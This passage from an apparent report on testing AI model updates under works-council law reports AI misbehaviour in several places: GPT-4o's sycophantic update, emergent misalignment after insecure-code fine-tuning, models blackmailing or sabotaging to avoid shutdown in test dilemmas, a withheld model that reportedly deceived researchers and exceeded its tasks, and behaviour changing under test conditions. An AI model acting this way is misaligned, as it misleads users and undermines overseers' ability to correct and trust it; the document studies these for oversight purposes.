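None of these suppliers makes a general promise to describe every change that could affect employees, so the fifth requirement is the hardest to meet. Ranft and Wannöffel recommend a duty to document updates. A large customer may be able to negotiate this, but a company with 80 employees will usually have to accept the standard terms.

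Many employers buy an assistant from a software company that uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The model supplier then emails its retirement notices to the software company, and the employer may never see them. The contract should oblige the software company to name the model, avoid aliases that the supplier can switch to a newer version, and forward every retirement notice within a few days. Employers who use Claude through a cloud platform can miss notices too, because Anthropic emails only customers of its own API. Amazon also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock.

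If the employer can't get better terms, the works agreement can still regulate what the employer itself does. It can require the employer to choose a fixed version where there is one, switch off automatic upgrades and use deferred release. For a product like Copilot, where the customer can't keep the model at a fixed version, the employer could run the same test cases every month. It would then discover an unannounced change within a few weeks, if the cases are good enough to reveal it.

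## Testing whether a changed model behaves differently

An employer that knows about a new model and can still run the old one can test whether the new one handles the company's work differently. Release notes aren't enough, because a review has to measure how often the results change on this company's cases, how often they are wrong, and which employees the errors affect. The supplier may also be unaware of the most important change, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

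### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Reward signals are ratings that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement and weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

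The finished update scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the experienced staff who tested it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see the mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

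OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively because it had expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that the release notes contained too little information. But even in fuller notes, OpenAI could not have warned anyone of a side effect it had missed.

A company that runs its test cases once a month would probably have missed this update, which lasted only a few days. The clerks might have noticed it, as OpenAI's testers did. A works agreement should therefore let complaints from experienced users trigger a test, even when the last results looked good.

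### Changes under an unchanged name

Researchers have measured differences between versions since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The two versions were explicitly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the drop as happening without any version change. The drop is evidence that a newer version can do worse at a task, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a model.

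A model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with delusions or conspiracy theories, using another AI model to play the user in 20-turn conversations. In October 2025 they tested a GPT-5 model through OpenAI's programming interface and compared the results with those of an August benchmark that had used the same model name and the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as contradicting the user. In October, helpful behaviour was about ten times as common as harmful behaviour.

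The sample was only fourteen conversations, and a different team had run the August tests. The model name also ended in "latest", so OpenAI could put a newer version behind it. Still, an employer that had approved this model in August would have been using one that behaved very differently two months later. The change was an improvement in this case, but the employer would have had no part in it.

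Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between products. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the ChatGPT window, although OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same model. An employer therefore has to test the product its staff use, not just the model inside it.

A fixed version name prevents most but not all of these surprises. Chishti and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on three bugs that affected its model Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. One bug misdirected up to 16% of requests. Customers who used a fixed version name could still get worse answers for a while.

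The suppliers' own test reports don't solve this problem. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven publish safety results with figures, and eight keep release notes, but only two use those notes to flag changes relevant to safety. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the company tested.

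A cheap test can detect that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities it assigns to possible beginnings of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, but they shift when someone alters the model, even by a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 access points at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 access points that OpenAI ran itself. Almost all the suspected changes involved models with freely downloadable weights, which many companies host. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

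The method requires a provider that reports these probabilities, and only 23% of the access points the team could reach on a large marketplace did. It also can't distinguish a harmless change in the server software from a new model that doubles somebody's workload. An employer could run a proper comparison whenever the method detects a change.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can have broad side effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the model also gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little effect when the code was presented as serving an educational purpose.

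Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker in a later experiment that Kaplan summarises, in which nine other models gave misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. A reviewer who asks only a few questions (the original study relied on eight) may therefore happen to choose those on which the model still behaves well.

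Kaplan measured the effect more carefully, using 6,000 medical questions that each had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan trained small models on different mixtures of the two kinds of answer, then tested, among other things, whether the models would turn down money, access or influence that they didn't need for their task. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table shows how much its share of acceptable answers differed from that of the same model trained only on correct advice.

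| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No change | 5 points lower |
| 50% | 1 point lower | 15 points lower |
| 75% | 1 point lower | 30 points lower |
| 100% | 12 points lower | 43 points lower |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the harmless one. A few sentences of reasoning hid about four fifths of the damage. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so IT departments like to shorten it or switch it off. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then switches reasoning off is using an untested system. The approved baseline should therefore include the reasoning setting, and the parties should test the model with reasoning on and off if the company may want to use both.

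The insurance company in the earlier examples would train its assistant on its fastest clerks' emails, but such harmless training can also have side effects. After training on correct medical advice only, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these two comparisons and treats them as exploratory, but the results agree with earlier research. If the insurer has told its assistant to refuse when a team leader asks it to rank the clerks, it should test after every fine-tuning whether the assistant still refuses.

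### A comparison test for the workplace

The clause on changed results measures change but not quality. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language models safely, recommends the same kind of count for decisions that matter to safety, to find the cases that people should look at. The parties need to know the right answers to tell whether a new version is worse.

For the assistant that sorts emails into ordinary and difficult ones, the test could go as follows:

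1. The insurer draws emails at random from the past year and removes personal data. The works council adds rare but important types, and the insurer counts these separately.
2. Two experienced clerks independently decide whether each email is ordinary or difficult, before either version has sorted it. A third settles disagreements.
3. The insurer runs the approved baseline and the new version on the same emails, through the program that the clerks use and with the same instructions, data sources and reasoning setting. It runs the baseline twice, as the clause on changed results requires.
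4. A program counts each version's errors. If people have to judge the results, as with drafts of replies, they don't know which version wrote which draft.
5. The two sides compare the rise in errors with a limit that they agreed before the test, such as one percentage point. Some manufacturers of medical devices agree similar limits with their regulator in advance.
6. They read a sample of the emails on which the two versions disagree.
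7. The insurer keeps the emails, results and settings, so that it can compare later versions even after the supplier has withdrawn the baseline.

The insurer should change only one thing at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes changing the model and instructions together as the riskiest kind of change, because nobody can tell which one caused a new error. If the insurer wants to change both, it can first test the new model with the old instructions.

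Chishti and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 programming tasks in three areas, with rules for each, and ran every task three to five times. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed with newer models. An average over all 25 tasks would have hidden this, which is a good reason to count each type of case separately. One function passed every check one day and failed one the next. The team suspects an unannounced change by the supplier, but with so few runs, chance is an equally good explanation. They acknowledge setting their limits by intuition.

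### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the approved version sorts 2% of emails wrongly and the parties want to notice a rise to 3%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases for each version:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real rise of this size in 80% of cases. For the insurer, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 emails per version.

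The number is much higher than most people would guess because errors are rare, the difference is small, and the formula divides by the square of the difference. With 1,000 emails, the smallest rise the insurer could reliably detect would be from 2% to about 4.2%, and with 300, from 2% to between 6% and 7%. Kaplan calculates that researchers need about 4,000 independent answers per model to tell 0.4% from 0.9%, more than many published studies have collected.

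The insurer can reduce the number by giving both versions the same emails, because most emails are easy for both and only the others provide information. If the new version fixes the old one's errors on 0.5% of the emails and makes new errors on another 1.5%, about 1,600 emails are enough. The insurer can't make up for a small collection by rewording its emails, because different wordings of one email tend to produce the same error. Six wordings each of 600 emails therefore provide far less information than 3,600 different emails. In Kaplan's data, comparisons using similar questions were up to three times as variable as they would have been with independent questions.

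Testing how the model sorts emails takes a manageable amount of work. At 30 seconds per email, two clerks who each sort all 3,800 emails spend about 63 hours in total, and the insurer can reuse their answers for every later update. Drafts take much longer because someone has to judge each new text. At two minutes per draft, 7,600 drafts would take more than 250 hours for a single update. The insurer could have another AI model judge them, as Kaplan did. To check the judge, Kaplan labelled 20 answers and a separate AI assistant labelled 60, and the judge agreed with them on 96% of the clear ones. Most of the uncertainty came from the models under test, not from the judge. Mistakes that the judge makes equally with both versions largely cancel out, but if it can't recognise a certain kind of error, it won't detect when the new version makes more of them.

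The parties also have to decide which side the remaining uncertainty should count against. Suppose the old version makes 76 errors in 3,800 emails (2.0%) and the new one makes 95 (2.5%). By the simple method for separate samples, the true change in the error rate is probably between a fall of 0.2 percentage points and a rise of 1.2. The employer would be right that the test found no significant rise, but the works council would also be right that a rise of more than one point is still possible.

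If an agreement treats a change as material only when the rise is statistically significant, an employer does best by testing very few cases, because a small test almost never finds a significant rise. It would be better to require the employer to rule out a rise above the limit, at least for systems that affect pay, workload or careers. The employer would then have a reason to test thoroughly, because a new version exactly as good as the old one would have to be tested on about 3,100 emails to have an 80% chance of passing, and about 5,100 to have a 95% chance.

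### False alarms and gradual decline

A company that tests often for significant differences will get false alarms. Suppose the insurer has ten AI systems that each change five times a year, and none of the 50 updates does any harm. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. The chance that all 50 avoid one is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. About half of these alarms will suggest an improvement and will not cause concern, but the chance of at least one false rise in errors is still 72%. After two or three such alarms, the people in charge may stop taking the test seriously.

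The insurer could use a stricter significance level. At 0.1% per test, the chance of any false alarm in 50 updates falls to about 5%, but each test then needs about 8,300 emails per version. The insurer could also repeat the test with fresh emails after an alarm and act only if the second test also finds a significant rise. This reduces the chance of acting on a false alarm in 50 updates to about 3%, but both tests detect a real rise from 2% to 3% only 64% of the time. That is acceptable for harmless routine systems. For a system that influences promotions, the parties should investigate after the first alarm.

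Small updates can add up to a large decline that no single test reveals. Suppose the approved model has an error rate of 2%, the insurer sets a limit of one percentage point on any rise, and ten updates each add 0.3 points. If the insurer compares each update only with the previous version, all ten pass and the error rate reaches 5%. Comparing each update with the approved baseline would show that the fourth exceeds the limit, with an error rate of 3.2%.

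Comparing with the baseline also requires far fewer cases. The insurer would need about 36,600 emails per version to detect a single step from 2% to 2.3%, but only about 600 to detect the full rise from 2% to 5%. No normal company has 36,600 emails with known answers, so testing only against the previous version would fail here even if the parties lowered the limit.

This protection weakens every time the parties approve a change. If they accept the fourth update, 3.2% becomes the new baseline, and the next four updates can raise the error rate to 4.4% before anyone has to seek approval again. The system profile should list the first approved version's error rate next to the current one, so that the works council can see how much it has changed in total.

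### What good scores can hide

A good test score is poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model was trained on similar cases. Some of Anthropic's older models had blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas, to avoid being shut down or to reach a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one such model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training examples also explained the ethical reasons. But training on similar cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits with different situations. The team calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

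Training that didn't resemble the test produced better results. The model learned to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas. It did just as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the training material, and it did better in a broader assessment.

The insurer can accidentally make the same mistake. If it fine-tunes the assistant on last year's emails and then tests it on them, the result will look excellent. The same can happen if it sends the test cases to its supplier and asks for improvements. The works council should keep some of the cases hidden from the supplier and the people who train the model, and replace some of them each year. *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of cases alongside the permanent one.

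Developers can run tests that no ordinary company could, and the results sometimes lead them to cancel a release. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had overruled its testers in 2025, but after the GPT-4o update it promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and it did so with Astra.

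People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. An employer that judged models only by job performance might have preferred it. The supplier's and employer's tests therefore complement each other. OpenAI can look for deception with methods and access the insurer lacks, but it doesn't know which of the insurer's emails count as difficult.

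Even a large workplace test can miss rare errors. If the assistant makes no serious mistakes in 3,800 emails, the true rate could still be as high as 0.08%. At that rate, an insurer that receives 5,000 emails a day would see about four serious mistakes a day.

A test of single answers also misses problems that develop during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred troubled users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly at the beginning and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 did so more towards the end. If clerks work with an assistant for an hour at a time, the test needs to include some long conversations.

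A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Kaplan's questions averaged six out of seven on a scale of how test-like they seemed. Behaviour changed no less on the most test-like questions than on the others, but the experiment could not rule out an effect. Testing with real emails from the company's own inbox is a good precaution because they look like ordinary work.

Comparing outputs cannot show whether clerks read more convincing drafts less carefully. If they do, the error rate of the finished replies may rise even though the assistant's has fallen. The insurer would have to check a sample of the replies clerks send, without recording who sent them.

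### Who could run the test

A large insurer already employs most of the people it needs for the test. The IT department can run both versions, experienced clerks can judge the cases, and the data protection officer can check that nobody is identifiable. The works council should choose the cases to hold back and be able to repeat the calculation. Few councils have a statistician, but the parties need one mainly at the start, to set the limit and the number of cases. The council could ask for an outside expert to do this.

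The employer should not leave the whole test to the department that wants the update. That department could choose easy emails or repeat the test until it passes. If it runs a test at the 5% level on five samples and reports only the most favourable result, the 5% limit offers little protection. The agreement can prevent this by requiring the insurer to register each test before it starts and to keep every result.

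The supply contract may restrict this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses on competing products that could extend to it. Cohere, for example, prohibits use of its service for benchmarking. A customer should get written permission to test new versions of its assistant and to show the results to the works council, even though it is not building a rival product.

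A company with 80 employees can't spend 63 hours labelling emails for one program. It could ask the software company that sells the assistant to run each new version on a few hundred of its cases and report the differences before the switch. An industry association and a union could maintain a shared collection of test cases for an occupation, such as insurance clerks or payroll staff, and split the cost among hundreds of firms. They would have to keep most of it secret, because suppliers could otherwise train their models on it. With only 300 emails of its own, the small company would notice if a new version failed badly, but it would depend on its employees to report smaller declines.

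## Using, suspending or withdrawing a changed system during a dispute

A test can show that a new model changes the clerks' work, but the parties may still disagree about what to do, so they need a rule for which version runs in the meantime. Negotiations over IT agreements typically take months, as the law firm GÖRG notes in *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025). At the insurance company, the replacement model classes fewer emails as difficult, so each clerk would answer 56 a day instead of 50. The works council objects, and the insurer wants to go ahead.

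### Which version runs

Under the Bavarian employers' template from bayme vbm, neither negotiations nor a disagreement about whether the parties have to negotiate stops the provisional rollout of an update. The template lists bracketed alternatives for new systems, such as deadlines or voluntary submission to a conciliation committee, but none for updates. The parties can set up a mediation panel with two members from each side, which meets within a month of a request and then has another month to find a solution. The panel decides by majority, so a proposal needs at least one vote from each side. If the panel fails, the parties can turn to the conciliation committee or the courts. The update stays in use throughout, and the template sets no limit on how long this provisional use can last.

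Deutsche Telekom allows provisional use of an updated system only under the general rules of its framework agreement. Bargmann reports that an escalation procedure begins if the two sides can't agree on a new function. The procedure can lead to a temporary block, a technical solution or the shutdown of the whole system. If Telekom has processed employee data in breach of the framework, it must block the data until a final review and may not use them for disciplinary measures.

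Disabled employees get less protection. If an expert reports that a system is not accessible, Telekom must draw up a plan to fix it, but the system can go live in the meantime. A blind clerk whose screen reader stops working after an update would suffer most from that delay.

The opposite rule, prior consent, applied at a German airport with about 1,800 employees. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung* (2021), a Federal Labour Court ruling, quotes at length from the airport's 2010 framework agreement, which covered changes to systems as well as their introduction. A steering committee could not approve a system for live use until the works council had consented. Heidelberg's university hospital combines notice and consent. According to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg's *Rechte/Beteiligung des Betriebsrats*, an annex on the works council's rights, the employer must inform the council before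 every new release and go through the full co-determination procedure if the release brings new applications. Both rules assume that the employer decides when to install a change.

Telekom also limits centrally planned trials of collaboration tools to three months and 100 employees. The works council still takes part in the usual way, and the only requirement waived is proof that the tool is ergonomic and accessible. A hundred people are about 0.1% of Telekom's German workforce, but they would be the insurer's entire customer service department. Smaller companies should therefore set the limit as a share of the employees who would use the system.

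### Who pays for the delay

The insurer receives 5,000 emails a day. It needs 100 clerks if each handles 50 emails a day, and about 89 if each handles 56. If a clerk costs €5,000 a month, the new model saves roughly €54,000 a month.

If the new model runs during the dispute, the insurer collects this money for as long as the talks last. Over four months that comes to more than €210,000, while the clerks answer 12% more emails. The insurer has no reason to hurry, and the works council can only end this by going to the conciliation committee or to court.

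If the old model runs during the dispute, the insurer forgoes €54,000 a month and the clerks lose nothing by waiting. The insurer will then accept almost any settlement that costs less than the delay. The works council could use this to get a fair daily quota, but also something unrelated, such as new office chairs.

A better rule for this case would let the insurer use the new model but keep the daily quota at 50 emails. The clerks would get the improved drafts at once, and only the disputed saving would have to wait. The works council could no longer hold up the undisputed benefits to win concessions elsewhere. This rule works because the insurer can separate the model's sorting from the workload that depends on it. With a tool that ranks applicants, the ranking itself is the disputed effect, so the only safe choice is to stop using the tool until the dispute is decided.

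Provisional use also needs an end date. If it expires after six weeks unless both sides or the committee's chairperson extend it, the employer has to seek a decision before then, whereas under the Bavarian rule the works council has to seek one.

### Going back to the old version

Suspending a change is easiest when the company develops the software itself, because its developers keep the earlier version and can reinstall it. They may have to convert data that employees have entered since the change.

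An employer using a cloud service can usually switch off only the functions for which the supplier provides a switch. If a new function has no switch, the employer must either accept it or give up the service. Giving up an AI assistant can create a lot of extra work. If clerks sorted the insurer's 5,000 emails by hand at ten seconds each, they would need about 14 hours a day in total. If each reply also took two minutes longer without drafts, that would add another 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people. The insurer knows that the works council will hesitate to demand a complete shutdown, because the clerks would have to do this work themselves.

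An employer that accesses a model through a programming interface can often go back to the old version by changing the model name in the settings, but only until the supplier retires that version. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the insurer switches on day 30 and the works council objects on day 45, only 15 days remain for a rollback. The mediation panel in the Bavarian template might not have met by then. The insurer should therefore switch early, while it can still go back, or settle the dispute before it switches. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers can keep the old version as long as it likes, but has to pay for the hardware and keep the system secure.

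Once the old model has gone, the parties can still choose between three substitutes:

- The insurer can switch off the sorting and hand out emails in the order they arrive. This removes the disputed effect, but some clerks will have bad luck and get more difficult emails than others.
- It can restrict the use of the results. The new model may sort emails so that specialists get the right ones, but not set anyone's daily quota.
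- It can move to another model. The insurer runs several candidates on its stored test emails and picks the one whose results are closest to those of the approved baseline, which need not be the successor that the supplier recommends. The other model is also a change, so the works council has to review it too.

Restricting use of the system is usually the best first step, because the employer can do it within a day and without the supplier's help. It works only if managers follow the restriction, and someone has to check that they do.

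A rollback may not remove what a model has learned from employees' data. In its template for individual systems, bayme vbm suggests recording that nobody can technically change training data afterwards, because the model holds them only as probabilities and relationships. "Deletion" may then mean adding a rule instructing the model not to use the information. Keeping a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning and returning to it is more reliable, but this is possible only if the supplier still supports that model.

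### What German works councils can have stopped

A late objection can undo little, as the airport's works council found. In autumn 2017 the airport investigated allegations against a former managing director. Without the works council's agreement, it searched the mailboxes of employees and managers and forwarded emails to an accounting firm and a law firm. The council demanded the names of the employees concerned, the deletion of the emails and of the two firms' analyses, and a ban on such searches without its consent. The labour court granted all these demands, and the regional labour court granted all except the deletion. In March 2021 the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected them all.

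The court's reason for rejecting the ban matters for every framework agreement. The 2010 agreement generally prohibited monitoring but allowed checks to prevent or uncover offences under certain conditions. By signing it, the works council had already exercised its right of co-determination over such checks, so it had no further say on individual searches. The court didn't regard this as giving up the right, because the agreement specified the checks' purpose and conditions.

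An employer could use the same reasoning for AI updates. If a framework states that updates are generally covered, the employer can argue that the council approved them when it signed. The council could reply that a clause allowing any update for an unlimited time specifies neither a purpose nor conditions. Nobody can be sure which argument would succeed, so a council that wants to approve certain changes separately should have that requirement written expressly into the agreement. The airport's agreement expressly required separate consent for special programs that analyse sensitive employee data, and the court took this as a sign that the parties had not wanted it elsewhere.

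The court rejected the request for deletion on a different ground. A works council can demand that the employer stop using a monitoring system introduced without the council's consent, but not that the employer undo the consequences, for instance by getting other companies to delete the data. If the insurer had sent its clerks' emails to a supplier for fine-tuning without consent, the council could make it stop using the assistant, but the supplier might keep the emails. The works agreement and the supply contract should therefore both include a duty to delete such emails.

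The works council had also relied only on its statutory right, so the court left open whether the searches had breached the agreement's rules. A council that has negotiated a detailed procedure should base its claim on both its statutory right and the agreement.

### Rulings on single functions

Updates often add one function to a system already in use, and two German disputes about single functions show how courts may treat this. In the first, a works council applied in June 2013 to have its employer's Facebook page shut down. The regional labour court that heard the case records that the two sides also failed to settle the dispute before a conciliation committee (Landesarbeitsgericht Düsseldorf, 2015). In December 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the page needed the council's consent insofar as visitors could post comments on it about employees' behaviour and performance (Bundesarbeitsgericht,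 *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite*, 2016). A works council can rely on this reasoning when an update adds a function that makes monitoring possible, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

In the second case, an employer set up a group calendar in Outlook without involving the works council and gave an individual employee a formal warning over it. Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg (2017), the regional labour court in Nuremberg, held that the instruction to use the calendar was ineffective and that the employer had to remove the warning from the employee's file. According to Covington, a court might likewise find that employees don't have to follow instructions based on an AI system introduced without consent.

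This gives employees some protection even if the works council does nothing. But an employee who refuses to use a new function takes a risk. If a court later finds that the function needed no consent, the refusal was a breach of duty.

Staff councils in the public sector have a weaker position. According to GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* (2024), two Federal Administrative Court decisions of May 2023 required that employees be likely to come under real pressure from monitoring, not just that a system be able to record their behaviour. The court found too little evidence of such pressure in disputes over public bodies' social media pages. A university's staff council may therefore find it harder than the Facebook works council to stop a new function, unless its agreement with the university gives it more rights than the law does.

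### Three cases that works councils lost

The January 2024 case before the Hamburg labour court set an early limit on co-determination over AI. According to *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024), by the law firm Rödl & Partner, the case began when a medical technology company decided to open its network to ChatGPT. The company issued guidelines and handbooks without involving the group works council. Employees could use ChatGPT in the browser, but had to create private accounts and pay any costs themselves. The council asked for an interim order forbidding employees to use ChatGPT and other AI systems.

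The court refused. The browser recorded which pages employees visited, but the parties had already signed an agreement on browsers. The employer couldn't see when or how anyone used ChatGPT, and data held only by OpenAI did not put employees under pressure from their employer. The guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which the employer may decide alone. The court also saw no concrete danger to employees' health.

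The ruling depends heavily on the employees' use of private accounts. If the company later bought a business version whose administrators could see usage data, the main reason for refusing the order would no longer apply, even though employees would be using much the same chatbot. The point about health also matters when a model is replaced. A council whose test shows that clerks must answer 12% more emails has better evidence than one that has only a general fear of stress, but it would still have to show that the extra work endangers the clerks' health.

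The Federal Labour Court's decision on Microsoft 365 concerned which works council has the right to consent to the software. The employer, a retail chain, wanted to use it at all its sites, with central administration and one shared cloud. The central works council agreed to this in April 2019. The local works council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees wanted to decide for its own site, at least on some modules such as Teams. In Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), the court confirmed that Microsoft 365 needs consent because the data it produces can reveal employees' behaviour and performance. Because the central administrator could see, for example, when users at every site were online, only the central works council could give that consent. The court rejected the local council's application and didn't order any change to the software.

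The judges also refused to divide the package into modules, and they considered it irrelevant whether the central council makes enough use of its right. So if an update to such a system causes trouble at one site, the local council has to persuade the central council to act. Employees at the affected site would notice a bad update first, so the agreement should let local councils report problems and give the central council a deadline for responding.

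The third case concerned what a conciliation committee can impose. An employer wanted to introduce a personnel system called "HCM – People Engine", and the parties reached a works agreement only in the committee. The works council then challenged the agreement, arguing that it lacked sufficient rules on data protection, including data processing in the United States. On 5 December 2024 the Hesse regional labour court upheld the agreement. Simmons & Simmons explain in *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) that the committee may decide only matters on which the works council has an enforceable right, and data protection as such isn't one of them. They report that the agreement contained some data protection rules but no full framework, while GÖRG says it had no specific ones.

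The council could still enforce rules on monitoring performance and behaviour. GÖRG also counts the system's purposes, access rights and interfaces to other systems among the usual contents of an agreement, but it considers bans on using evidence voluntary. If that is right, a works council could lose one of the most useful safeguards for provisional use. Telekom's rule against disciplinary measures based on wrongly processed data, for example, came from an agreement that management signed willingly. A council with a less cooperative employer might not get such a rule from a committee. Simmons & Simmons note that other regional courts may not follow the Hesse decision.

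### French orders against AI pilots

French courts have stopped several AI projects, even though French works councils have weaker rights over new technology. The employer must consult the council (comité social et économique, or CSE) before introducing the technology but doesn't need its consent.

In the best-known case, employees were already using several AI applications in a "pilot phase" before the employer had finished consulting its CSE about them. The CSE went to the court in Nanterre, near Paris. *Semaine sociale Lamy* (2025), a legal journal, reports that the employer argued it was still experimenting and had not yet introduced anything. On 14 February 2025, the judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended. According to the law firm CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the judge found that the pilot had gone beyond a trial and was a first implementation, because some of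 the tools had been in use for several months. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq adds that the company had to pay a fine.

The order leaves room for a short test. According to another commentary on Mondaq, the judge seemed to require consultation only after the first real use, so it is unclear whether a very small trial would need it. Limits like Telekom's would help an employer show that a system is still being tested. The same commentary estimates that consulting first would cause a delay of one month, or two if the CSE calls in an expert. That is short for a new system, but longer than some suppliers wait between updates.

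Five months later the court in Créteil went further against the publishing group Infopro Digital. Management had refused to consult at all, arguing that generative AI was not a new technology and wouldn't affect jobs or the organisation of work. According to the French journalists' union SNJ, the court ordered the company to switch off all the generative AI tools it had given employees until it had completed the consultation. The company would owe €1,000 for each day it failed to comply. It also had to pay each of the works councils involved €5,000 in damages and €2,000 towards legal costs.

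The penalty is small for a company that saves more than €1,000 a day with AI. The insurer in the example saves about €2,600 per working day, so it would gain by paying the penalty and continuing to use the system. A penalty is effective only if it exceeds the profit from continued use, or if ignoring a court would harm the company enough in other ways.

French courts don't require consultation on every tool. On 10 February 2026 the court in Paris decided that introducing Microsoft's Copilot 365 was not an important project and so didn't require consultation, as CMS reports in *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. Less than two weeks earlier, the Nanterre court had again ordered an employer to consult, in a case brought by the works council of CS Group. If introducing Copilot doesn't always require consultation, a French works council will have difficulty demanding consultation when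 Microsoft merely replaces the model behind it.

### Politico and the 60-day notice

Journalists at the American news organisation Politico had no works council and relied on their union contract. The contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affected their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement by the union that won the case, describes the two products in dispute. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate without human editing. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers, also without editorial review. Both products' output contained factual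 errors.

The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the duties of notice, negotiation and human oversight. The decision left the two sides to work out a remedy, which they negotiated for months. Politico then agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, as NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

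The Politico case shows that a contract can make a notice procedure enforceable without German co-determination. It also shows how a procedure and a fixed limit can support each other. If Politico had only failed to give notice, it could have offered late notice and relaunched the same tools. Late notice would not have been enough because the tools also lacked human oversight.

However, the clause covers the introduction of "new" tools, so Politico could argue that it doesn't have to give notice when it puts a new model inside an approved tool. The remedy also came too late to affect the coverage that started the dispute, because readers had seen the error-filled summaries more than a year before the arbitrator ruled.

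### Fast orders and slow rulings

The table shows how long these disputes lasted and how many updates a supplier could have released in that time at a rate of one every six weeks. The file numbers for the Hamburg and Créteil cases include the year the court registered each case, which sets a maximum for how long it can have taken.

| Dispute | Result | Time | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page, Germany | One function needed consent | 3½ years from application to final ruling | About 30 |
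| Airport emails, Germany | The works council lost | Over 3 years from investigation to final ruling | About 29 |
| Microsoft 365, Germany | The local works council lost | Almost 3 years from central consent to final ruling | About 25 |
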